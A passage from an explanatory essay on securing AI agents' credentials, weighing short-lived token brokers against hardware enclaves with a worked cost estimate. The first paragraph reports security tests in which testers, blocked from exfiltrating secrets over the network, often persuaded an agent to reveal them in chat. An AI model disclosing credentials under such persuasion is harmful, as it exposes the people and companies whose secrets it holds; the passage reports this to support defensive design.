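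Security tests of agents also support starting there. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by its security team, which found credentials in environment variables, settings files, Git repositories and command histories. Even when network restrictions stopped the team from sending secrets out directly, it could often persuade the agent to reveal them in chat. An enclave around those agents and their secrets wouldn't have prevented this. NVIDIA recommends a broker that issues narrow, short-lived tokens and revokes them when the task ends.

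An enclave makes more sense for a company that stores credentials for many customers and can't replace them with short-lived ones. A hosting platform might hold 100,000 API keys, and one break-in at its broker could expose them all. Customers may also want protection from the platform's own staff. An enclave is also useful when the broker has to run on someone else's machine or on the same machine as the orchestrator.

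The slowdown from an enclave is usually small, so most of the cost is staff time. Someone has to review each release, approve its measurement, keep the key server running and install firmware updates quickly. Imagine that this costs $60,000 a year, that an intruder has a 2% chance each year of gaining root on the broker's machine, and that the enclave would keep the credentials secret in three-quarters of those cases. If *V* is the damage from losing every credential in the broker, the enclave prevents an expected loss of

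0.02 × 0.75 × *V* = 0.015*V*

a year. It pays for itself when *V* is above $4 million. These numbers are invented, and a company would struggle to estimate its own, but they show why the answer can differ so much between one coding agent and a platform with thousands of customers.

Shorter lifetimes and narrower permissions reduce *V* itself, and they still help if the enclave fails. A company should therefore make those changes first, then decide whether the remaining credentials justify an enclave. In the example, those are mainly the refresh token and the website password, because the company no longer has a model API key and the app's private key is already in a device that won't release it. If the company later offered the agent to other businesses and stored refresh tokens and passwords for thousands of their employees, it would have good reason to move the broker into an enclave.
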